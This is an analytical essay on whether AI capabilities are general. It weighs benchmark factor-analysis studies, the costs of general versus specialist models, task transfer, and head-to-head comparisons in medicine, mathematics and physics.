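If Anyone Builds It treats generality as a matter of degree and doesn't claim that it is unlimited. Deep Blue could play only chess. The methods behind AlphaGo later produced systems that played chess and Atari video games very well, but those systems still couldn't fetch milk from a shop. Generality depends on how much a system can learn rather than how much it already knows. Someone who memorises the route from home to each shop may reach those shops faster, but someone who studies a map of the town can find a way anywhere, avoid heavy traffic and help to plan new streets. According to the supplement, there is no mature theory of how generality works and no agreed way to measure it.

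The example is less decisive than it looks, because natural selection, which has no mind, also produced both the falcon and the whale. A designer of many specialised things therefore doesn't have to be intelligent in the way a person is. But natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce flyers and divers, while people flew the first powered aeroplane in 1903 and reached the deepest point in the ocean in 1960. Natural selection is also a general process, since the same cycle of variation and selection shaped both animals.

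Garfinkel replies more directly that applied science is many tasks rather than one. No single person can make a modern chip, for example. Some people purify silicon, others design lenses, mix chemicals, lay out circuits or look for faults, and most of them couldn't do each other's jobs. If specialists can make a chip together, perhaps specialised AI systems could too, in which case the existence of chips wouldn't show that any one system has to be general.

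This is a good argument against the idea that one brilliant mind designed each machine, but a weaker one against the claim about the kind of mind involved, because the lens designer and the chemist could have learned each other's trade. The division of labour also had to be developed. When engineers first made integrated circuits around 1960, nobody had trained for the jobs that now make up the industry. People had to work out what those jobs were, learn them and keep changing them as the chips improved. Specialised AI systems could take over today's jobs without being able to do this, unless one of them can create new specialists.

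## Whether the abilities of AI models rise together

If mental abilities were as separate as a crane and a washing machine, an AI model that was excellent at mathematics might be useless at law or programming. Researchers can check how often this happens because developers and testing firms publish the scores of hundreds of models on the same benchmarks. They use a method from research on human intelligence, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

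### Treating models as people who take tests

A researcher starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researcher then rescales each column so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of how much the models differ, is 1. If every pair of columns correlates positively, the models show the same positive manifold as people do.

Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. This sum is called the first principal component, or here the general component. The share of total variance it explains indicates how well one number can summarize the whole table.

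Suppose *k* benchmarks all correlate at *r*. The total variance is *k*, since each column contributes 1. The best weights are equal, and if their squares add up to 1, the weighted sum has a variance of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. So

share explained = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*

The share of variance explained by the general component is not directly comparable between studies that use different numbers of benchmarks. Even if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, the component would explain 25 per cent of the variance with four benchmarks and 7 per cent with 14. A share of 64 per cent requires correlations of about 0.52 among four benchmarks and 0.61 among 14. A share of 92 per cent requires about 0.89 and 0.91.

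### A reported rise and fall

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, covering February 2019 to December 2025. Only 246 of the table's 546 cells contain a score (45 per cent, although the paper gives 42), so the main analyses use four benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs). Some analyses add a fifth, GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions).

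All 28 correlations among the eight benchmarks with enough data were positive, and they averaged 0.82. For the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, the general component explained 90 per cent of the variance. The usual figure for human tests is 40 to 60 per cent.

Krakauer then analysed the models separately by release period.

| Release period | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
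| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | too few models |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| September 2024 onwards | 64% (4 models) | too few models |

The fall from 92 to 64 per cent is the most striking result, but the 64 per cent figure comes from only four models and four benchmarks. Four models can differ from their average in only three independent ways, so the general component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

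The paper also suggests that a second dimension appeared in this period, because the next component had a variance of 1.88, above the threshold of 1 that researchers often use. That figure can't be right, because four benchmarks have a total variance of 4, and if the general component takes 64 per cent of it, only 1.44 is left for everything else. Software that divided by the number of models in one step and by one less in another would produce an error of this size. Correcting for this gives 1.41, which is still above the threshold but is based on only four models. Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't confirm a second dimension. In every larger sample, a comparison with randomly shuffled scores supported only the general component.

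The fall from 92 to 77 per cent on five benchmarks is better supported. Krakauer attributes it to developers specialising, for example by training models to reason at length or write code, and argues that general progress can't explain it because each period was short. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six, so the earlier models may have differed more in overall quality, which would raise all the correlations. Average scores also rose from 59 to 80 per cent, which left less room for good models to differ on the easier benchmarks. Each group had only seven models, so a couple of unusual releases could account for much of the change.

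When Krakauer pooled all the periods, the general component always explained more than 90 per cent of the variance on four benchmarks. Part of this reflects time, since newer models are better at nearly everything. Removing the average improvement over time reduced the share on five benchmarks from 90 to 77 per cent, but every correlation stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. A model that was unusually good for its date on one benchmark was usually good for its date on the others. This is stronger evidence against independent abilities than the raw 90 per cent.

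The paper emphasizes a "great rotation" in what the general component measures, which occurred when DeepSeek V3 was added to the sample. The weights turned by only 6.4 degrees, so the old and new directions were nearly identical (their cosine is 0.994). The paper also reports that the effective number of dimensions on five benchmarks rose to 1.9, but the variances it lists for all 19 models imply about 1.2.

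### Trade-offs beneath the general component

Krakauer next subtracted the general component from the scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer concluded that, apart from the general component, models trade off one ability against another.

Much of this result follows from arithmetic. Suppose a student scores 60 in history and 70 in physics. The student's average is 65, so the scores differ from it by −5 and +5. Every student's two differences have opposite signs, even if the student is improving at both subjects. With *k* benchmarks that have equal weights and equally large remainders, the average correlation between the remainders has to be −1/(*k* − 1). For five benchmarks that is −0.25, and the paper, whose weights were nearly equal, found almost exactly that. The average would have been negative even if the remainders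 were pure noise.

The individual correlations are more informative. After the subtraction, competition mathematics and PhD-level science correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and short programs at 0.53. School arithmetic and PhD-level science correlated at −0.80, and this contrast was about equally strong in both of the periods with enough data. So some models are relatively better at hard reasoning and others at routine execution. But when Krakauer removed only the trend over time, school arithmetic and PhD-level science still correlated at 0.47, which we would not expect if one got worse as the other improved. Improving a penguin's wings for diving makes them worse for flying, but these scores show no trade-off of that kind.

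### One factor or several

Earlier studies disagreed about how many factors explain models' scores. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which includes completing sentences. Kearns notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) that these tasks correlated at only 0.56 on average. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, which correlated at 0.73 on average.

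Most studies from 2026 also find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75 per cent of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks, but adds that many of the benchmarks measure much the same thing. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creative work, such as storytelling. One creativity factor explained 81.5 per cent of the variance and remained after the researchers controlled for reasoning ability.

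Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined whether benchmarks based on paid professional work measure something that academic tests miss. The data came from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, the firm that ran the robot tests, where 96 model configurations (models at particular settings, such as high or low effort) had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between the benchmarks was 0.79. For that correlation, the formula above gives a general component of 81 per cent, and the measured figure was 79.4 per cent. By a rule chosen in advance, Zhu found one factor, and the four work benchmarks didn't form a separate one.

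Zhu then hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from their scores on the other 11. A simple average of those 11 scores accounted for 77 per cent of the differences between models on the hidden benchmark, while three factors accounted for 81 per cent. This small improvement was statistically reliable with the most accurate prediction method but disappeared with some less accurate ones. So models have some real differences in their strengths and weaknesses, but a single number accounts for most of the differences between them.

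The research group Epoch AI uses this regularity to rank models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model *m* has a single capability, *C*ₘ, and that a benchmark *b* has a difficulty, *D*_b, and a slope, α_b. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−α_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b)))

A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly its score changes above and below that point. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. The software estimates all these values together, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. The scale is arbitrary and is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet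 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a principal component analysis of the underlying scores to describe what this index leaves out. The general component explained about half the variance. Only one other component could be distinguished from noise, and only barely. Models that scored high on it were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

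### Why the studies differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI included video games, factory simulations and operating a computer, and found a general component that made up about half as large a share of the total as in Krakauer's five academic and coding tests. Epoch AI also found that benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, correlate somewhat more strongly than benchmarks of different types, with median rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.68. *ADELE technical blog* points out that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and that AI may need a different set.

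Researchers also use different rules for deciding how many factors to count. Zhu contrasts studies that found one factor with a study by Maimon and colleagues, which used a more permissive rule and found eight factors in 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

Score ceilings can hide a relationship between abilities. If every recent model scores between 96 and 98 per cent on an old test, the remaining differences may come mostly from ambiguous questions and luck, and will hardly correlate with scores on other tests. By contrast, a list of models that runs from GPT-2 to the newest systems will produce high correlations between almost any two tests, because the old models fail at both.

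The models are also less independent of each other than randomly chosen people are. A handful of developers made all 39 models in Krakauer's sample, and models from one developer often share training data and methods. Zhu's study counted near-copies of one model as separate models. Counting each model only once raised the main factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5 to 90.2 per cent.

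Training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, may be a common cause of high scores on different benchmarks. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. If ten benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with training compute and have nothing else in common, any two of them will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the general component will explain (1 + 9 × 0.64) ÷ 10, or about 68 per cent, of the variance. Kearns found that adjusting scores for model size lowered their average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. For the newest models, whose size is often secret, Zhu adjusted for release date instead. This reduced the main factor's share of the variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the sample was too small to rule out the possibility that there was no real reduction.

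If compute improves many abilities at once, that matters to the comparison with physical machines, so its effect is more than a statistical confounder. But as compute increases over time, developers also collect more training data for each skill that customers want.

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for why models' abilities rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models have many abilities because customers demand them all. The contingent world is close to the premise of the bundle argument, since abilities would occur together in a model for the same kind of reason that legs and a gut occur together in a hare. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but Epoch AI treats Claude's distinctive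 profile as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

These tables also leave out most of the systems the bundle argument is about. A chess engine would score zero on every benchmark in Krakauer's table, so nobody includes it. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own field. The correlations therefore describe general-purpose models, and can't show that a good specialised system is impossible to build.

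### A profile of strengths and gaps

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead compared models with people. They defined AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as an educated adult's. They divided such thinking into ten abilities, based on the three-level model of human intelligence, and made each worth 10 per cent of the total score.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
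|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This unevenness is compatible with the studies that find a large general factor, because a factor analysis compares models with each other. If every model scores zero at storing memories, those scores have no variance and drop out of the analysis. All the models could rise together on everything else and still be unable to store memories.

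Later models have overtaken some of these scores. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback about right and wrong answers, and half credit for induction. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's paper on the model it released under that name in September 2026, reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. The zero for adaptation is therefore out of date, and the score for induction probably is too. GPT-5 also scored nothing for visual reasoning, whereas newer models can steer a simulated robot around a room using its camera. In mathematics, GPT-5 already had full marks by the standard of an educated adult. GPT-6 Astra is far beyond that standard, with 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, but its mathematics score cannot rise above GPT-5's because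 the scale stops at full marks.

The score of zero for storing memories is harder to update. The tests include recalling a conversation from the day before and still using a new accounting format explained earlier in the week. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* describes the result as a form of amnesia, which developers work around by giving the model a very long text to read each time.

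Such gaps can lower scores on tests of other abilities. The programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra achieved its 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own testing software, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. It scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software. Much of what looked like weak reasoning was apparently trouble keeping track of earlier work, so these two abilities are less separate than they appear in the table.

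Fourati objects to the total score because averaging lets strengths make up for gaps. A system that scores 60 per cent on all ten abilities and one that scores 100 on six and zero on four both average 60. The objection is reasonable if the abilities depend on each other, as memory and reasoning do here. If they were independent, like separate products, a simple sum would be fairer. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* therefore calculates the total under a range of assumptions about how far one ability can compensate for another.

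### Whether uneven abilities can be ranked

When two models have different strengths, which one ranks higher depends on the tests. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software benchmarks alone, Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 five points ahead overall on an index made from a different set of tests. A programmer and a mathematician could reasonably disagree about which model is better, and more testing would not settle the disagreement.

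Such disagreements disappear if one system is ahead on every ability, because any sensible way of weighting the abilities then gives the same order. For two systems with 14 unrelated abilities, the chance that one of them leads on all 14 is 2 × (1/2)¹⁴, or 1 in 8,192. As the correlations between abilities approach 1, it becomes nearly certain that one system leads on all of them. A strong general component therefore lets people rank many pairs of models without deciding how much each ability is worth.

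Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) made a similar point in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody dated 1 April. They give seven mock proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, since it could refer to height, volume, weight or even the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Because there are infinitely many measures, any machine will supposedly be larger than people on some and smaller on others. They concede in a footnote that lamp posts exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

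The joke works because a cargo ship is obviously larger than a person, even without an agreed formula for size. The ship is taller, wider, longer and heavier. A person still exceeds the ship on some measures, such as height per kilogram, but that doesn't make being run over by the ship any less dangerous. As in the baseball example, an AI system could be ahead of people on every dimension that matters.

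The parody shows that this is possible, but gives no reason to expect it. Geometry ties together the height, volume and weight of a solid object, while abilities may be linked much more loosely. The correlations between models also don't show how models compare with people. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) explains that its indices reflect how hard tasks are for AI models, not for humans, so a task that people find trivial can count as very difficult.

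By this standard, GPT-5's abilities were still uneven, since it matched an educated adult in mathematics but stored no long-term memories. Newer models have filled several of the gaps. But in November 2026, Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026), and none met the standard that the organisation expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

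## One general model or many specialised ones

Benchmark scores show that the abilities of general-purpose models tend to rise together, but they don't settle whether developers would do better to build one such model or many specialist systems. That depends on what each approach costs and how well the resulting systems work. Cost and performance both depend on transfer, the gain on one task from training on another.

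### Drexler's services and the arrival of general models

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* led many readers to expect that companies would train a separate model for each task. One firm would train a translator from scratch, using as little computation as the job required, and another would train a different model to stack boxes. Companies would start with the tasks that were cheapest to automate and move on to the most expensive, and "general intelligence" would be a name for all these services together.

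Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the report had missed a crucial change in how developers build AI. They now train one large model on very broad data, then adapt it to particular tasks with a little further training. Training a new model for every task made sense when models were small, but it is extremely wasteful when a good one takes about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train.

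Barnett illustrated this with invented figures. If automating each task costs $1 trillion, companies will automate tasks slowly, starting with the most profitable. But if a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it costs $1 billion per task, the second task costs a thousandth as much as the first, and automation spreads quickly. Barnett also expected that only a few firms could afford to build the best general models, and that a flaw in one might appear in every service based on it. He called this an update to Drexler's model, not a refutation, since companies could still adapt a general model to narrow jobs.

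Drexler reviewed his own report the same year. He thought its abstract model still fitted the facts well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined separate specialised systems for different services, but a single technology was now translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialised services easier to produce. He conceded that language models had weakened but not defeated his argument that a single general system would be too complex. He still saw no persuasive reason to prefer one powerful agent to a set of systems with limited roles.

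This defence works if the prediction was about services, because a general model that translates a letter on request provides a bounded service. But the bundle argument predicts that, like cranes and washing machines, separate systems will do separate jobs, and people now use the same model for many of those jobs.

### When a general model becomes cheaper

Barnett's argument can be written as a simple cost model. Suppose each specialist costs *S* to develop, a general model costs *G*, and adapting the general model to a task costs *a*. For *n* tasks, the specialists cost *nS* in total and the general model costs *G* + *na*. The general model is therefore cheaper when

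*n* > *G*/(*S* − *a*)

If *G* is 1,000, *S* is 12 and *a* is 2, the threshold is 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 tasks.

| Number of tasks | Cost of separate specialists | Cost of one adapted general model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 1,020 |
| 50 | 600 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 500 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 |

With Barnett's figures, the two approaches cost the same for one task, and the general model is cheaper for two or more. But the result is sensitive to the cost of adaptation. If *a* were 11 instead of 2, the threshold would rise from 100 tasks to 1,000, and if adaptation cost as much as training a specialist, the general model would never be cheaper. An individual customer doesn't need 100 tasks, however, because the developer can spread *G* over all the model's users.

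The formula leaves out running costs. Suppose each use of the general model costs *d* more than each use of a specialist, and each task comes up *u* times. The threshold becomes

*n* > *G*/(*S* − *a* − *ud*)

If *d* is 0.001 and each task comes up 5,000 times, the threshold doubles to 200 tasks. At 10,000 uses per task, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the general model never becomes cheaper. This favours specialists for simple, very common jobs, such as filtering spam. Differences in running costs can be large. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that the most expensive model in its comparison took 500 times as much computation as MedGemma 4B, a small medical model that Google adapted from its general-purpose Gemma.

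The formula also assumes that all the systems are equally good, which matters if a cheap translation system makes a mistake in a contract. And it assumes that there are enough examples to train a specialist for every task. A brand-new task won't have enough, but a general model may be able to do it from written instructions.

Sometimes the data exist but only one organisation has them. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 0.1 billion weights, trained on a hospital's own records to sort patients' requests. It sorted them better than a general-purpose model with 7 billion weights and a larger medical model, neither of which had trained on those records. The study acknowledges that this comparison is uneven. The result shows the value of the hospital's data more than the value of a small model, because the hospital could have fine-tuned a general model on the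 same records.

### How tasks help and hinder each other

Adapting a model to a new task takes little extra training only if the model can reuse what it has already learned. A network that has learned English grammar from novels doesn't have to learn it again from contracts. A network that detects edges and textures in pictures of cats can use the same features to recognise lorries.

Tasks affect each other because training changes weights that they share. For each weight, the training algorithm calculates how much the error would change if that weight increased slightly. The list of these numbers is the gradient, and the algorithm moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. If *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gradients for two tasks, a step of size η that considers only the first task has this effect on the second:

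change in error on task 2 ≈ −η(*g*₁ · *g*₂)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. If a network has two weights, with *g*₁ = (3, 1), *g*₂ = (2, −1) and η = 0.01, the sum is 6 − 1 = 5, so one training step on the first task lowers the error on the second by about 0.05. If *g*₂ were (−2, 1) instead, the same step would raise that error by about 0.05, an effect called negative transfer.

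A single word can cause this kind of conflict. In a film review, "positive" is good news, but in a medical report a positive test often means the patient is ill. A network that gives the word a single meaning will get worse at one kind of text as it improves on the other. A network with enough capacity can learn to use the surrounding words to tell which meaning applies.

An example shows why capacity matters. Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, and its error is (*w* − 2)² on one task and (*w* − 4)² on another. Two separate networks could each reach zero error. A shared network does best at *w* = 3, with an error of 1 on each task. If the developer adds a second weight that applies only to the second task, the shared network can reach zero error on both.

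In *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild*, Arivazhagan and colleagues at Google (2019) trained one translation model on 103 languages. Languages with few examples were translated better than in separate models, while those with the most examples were translated worse. A larger shared model recovered much of the loss, which suggests that the interference came partly from limited capacity. Developers can add capacity to a model, but a bird can't resolve the conflict between a wing suited to flying and one suited to diving in the same way.

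Adapting a model can also damage its existing abilities, because the new examples change weights that those abilities rely on. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a general-purpose model, Llama-3.1-8B, with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned for medicine. UltraMedical did worse on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms. The extra training had made it rely too heavily on a few components that respond to jargon, without reorganising its knowledge. MedGemma, by contrast, lost only a little of its general ability when Google adapted it, so the damage depends on how developers train the model.

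### Where specialists lead and where they lost their lead

Chess programs are still a strong case for specialisation. The best are rated about 3,600 on computer rating lists, and Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the standard formula gives a player rated 700 points higher an expected score of 98 per cent. Chess suits a specialist because its rules are fixed, every game has a clear result and a program can practise against itself without limit.

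Predicting protein structure has some of the same advantages. The question is precise, the answers can be checked against experiments, and AlphaFold 2 could learn from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over half a century. In a 2020 prediction contest, it had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of its rivals. A general-purpose model can benefit from running such specialised models as tools, but this doesn't mean it has the skill itself.

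Specialised models lost their lead much sooner in work that people do mainly with language. In 2023, the financial news company Bloomberg built a language model with 50 billion weights and trained it on text that was about half financial. Li and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). On questions that required calculations from company reports, Bloomberg's model scored 43 per cent and GPT-4 scored 76 per cent. Bloomberg's model was still slightly better at picking out the names of people and organisations.

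In medicine, too, a general model overtook a specialised one. In May 2023, Google's medically tuned Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5 per cent on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Six months later, researchers at Microsoft got 90.2 per cent from GPT-4 without medical fine-tuning. Their method, Medprompt, gives the model similar questions with worked answers and has it reason step by step. It then shuffles the multiple-choice options several times and takes the most common answer. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites Medprompt as evidence that prompting alone can match or exceed specialised medical training on standard tests.

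### Mathematics and physics

A computer can check a formal proof, which made mathematics look like a good field for specialised systems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two of Google DeepMind's specialised systems together scored 28 points out of 42, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. In 2025, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google each scored 35. They worked from the problems' ordinary wording and within the contestants' time limit.

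OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For 80 years, most mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. The model found arrangements with at least *n*¹⁺ᵟ such pairs for some fixed δ above zero, which is far more than a grid gives when *n* is very large.

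OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The proof also illustrates an advantage of broad knowledge, because it applies ideas from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary whole numbers, to a geometry problem. A system that knew only geometry would not have had these ideas. Number theorists already knew them, but it was a great surprise to see them used in this problem.

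A post by thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that an internal version of Astra, its next major model, produced these later results. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the prices it charged for an earlier model.

In October, OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics and made progress on 372. It fully solved 63 per cent of those 372, or about 6 per cent of all the problems it tried, and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says each result took, on average, computation equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful consumer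 service. OpenAI calls the system only an "internal frontier model", so the October results are weaker evidence for general training than the May proof. But even if the system had extra training in mathematics, one model worked across fields in which few mathematicians could follow each other's research.

A physics test shows more clearly how broad the available models already are. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. Without AI, a typical problem would take a world expert in its area about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring areas considerably longer. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess. When the models could search the web and write programs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of $2.33 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46,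 Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two open-weight models solved 27 and 21.

Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of these problems. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first, but the experts checked and found errors in their own solutions. Without web search, Astra and Opus each solved 46, although many of the problems depended on formulas from the research literature. The models had apparently memorised much of that literature, which reduces a specialist's usual advantage in knowledge.

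Neither the mathematics releases nor the physics test included a specialist AI system, so they show that general-purpose models can match experts but not whether they beat the best specialist software. The models in the physics test also wrote and ran programs for much of the numerical work. Each made only one attempt at each problem in each condition, so small differences in score mean little. An expert had also already chosen the calculations. In the researchers' experience, current models are poor at choosing interesting problems or switching to an easier related problem when they get stuck.

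### Direct comparisons in 2026

Direct comparisons are most common in medicine, where doctors already use both kinds of system. OpenEvidence is a specialised tool that answers clinical questions from medical literature. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a dispute that began in June, when Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published a study in which three general-purpose models outperformed OpenEvidence and another medical tool. Twelve physicians judged the answers to 100 real clinical questions, and a panel of three AI models judged the answers to 500 questions from standard tests. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging serious flaws in the method and an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann said the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests.

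Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence. The physicians judged answers in their own specialities and did not know which system had written them. The table shows each system's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

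| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence ran the data collection, and only 1.2 per cent of the physicians it contacted completed the survey. Each study also took its real clinical questions from users of the kind of system that did best in it. Oermann's came from users of a hospital version of ChatGPT. Doctors may send different questions to different tools, but that can't fully explain OpenEvidence's lead, because it also led by 14.1 points on accuracy when Feng and colleagues used questions from HealthBench, an independent set. They attribute its success to engineering and customisation for physicians, and say that general-purpose models might do better with more careful prompts.

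Adam Rodman, a physician whom Spichak interviewed, uses both kinds of model. He looks up drug doses with OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general-purpose model for a second opinion. *PsychiatryBench* found a similar division. The specialised model MedGemma beat nearly all the general-purpose models at identifying specific disorders, but trailed the best of them at open-ended work such as planning treatment.

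Outside medicine, recent results mostly favour general models. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tests how well models interpret evidence from scientific experiments. The average score was 37.3 per cent for 24 general-purpose models and 25.0 per cent for four models specialised in science. *ELBench* (2026) tested two models adapted for education, and neither scored highest on either set of educational tasks. Within months of the adapted models' release, general-purpose models had matched or exceeded their scores through ordinary updates. A specialised model can therefore go out of date even if its field hasn't changed, which adds a maintenance cost that the simple cost model leaves out.

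Most of these comparisons don't separate the effects of specialisation from those of size and age. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* points out that the best general models are usually newer and much larger than the specialised ones, so a specialised model's worse performance doesn't show that specialised training is useless. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that general-purpose models consistently outperformed medical ones on clinical cases, but that the medical models did well for their size.

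A fairer test compares two versions of the same model. *MedMeta* (2026) tested MedGemma and the general-purpose Gemma on drawing conclusions from groups of medical studies. When both had to rely on memory, AI judges rated MedGemma's conclusions higher. When the researchers supplied the relevant texts, neither human experts nor AI judges found a significant difference. In this case, specialised training mainly gave the model knowledge that a search system could supply instead.

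### Mixture-of-experts models

Some general-purpose models seem to contain specialists. In an ordinary language model, every piece of text passes through all the weights in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and adds a router that chooses among them. The router scores the experts for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and activates only the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds their outputs, giving more influence to those with higher scores:

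output = Σ *p*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *x* is the layer's representation of the token, *E*ᵢ is a chosen expert and *p*ᵢ is that expert's share of the combined output. Using only the chosen experts gives the model more capacity without a matching increase in computation. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, has about 47 billion weights but uses only 13 billion for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, has 671 billion and uses 37 billion.

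Despite their name, the experts usually don't specialise in subjects such as law or biology. Nobody assigns them subjects. The router and the experts learn together, and developers often add a penalty for uneven use, which makes the router less likely to send a whole subject to one expert. Mistral's researchers found no obvious division by topic in Mixtral. Biology papers and philosophy papers went to much the same experts, while the indentation in computer code tended to go to particular ones. Each layer also has its own set of experts, so there is no single "biology expert" that someone could take out and sell.

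Developers can create a clearer division by subject. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) starts with a trained model, adds experts for several subjects and teaches the router to recognise each subject. Ordinary questions go mainly to a general expert. This method preserved general ability better than the others tested, and every other method that turned the model into a mixture of experts reduced it. But the subject experts still depend on the rest of the network to process language, so they are not separate models.

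The experts in most mixture-of-experts models therefore specialise in fine-grained functions that don't match the jobs people want done. These models support Goldfeder and colleagues' expectation that a capable system benefits from internal specialisation, but not the prediction that separate systems will replace a general one.

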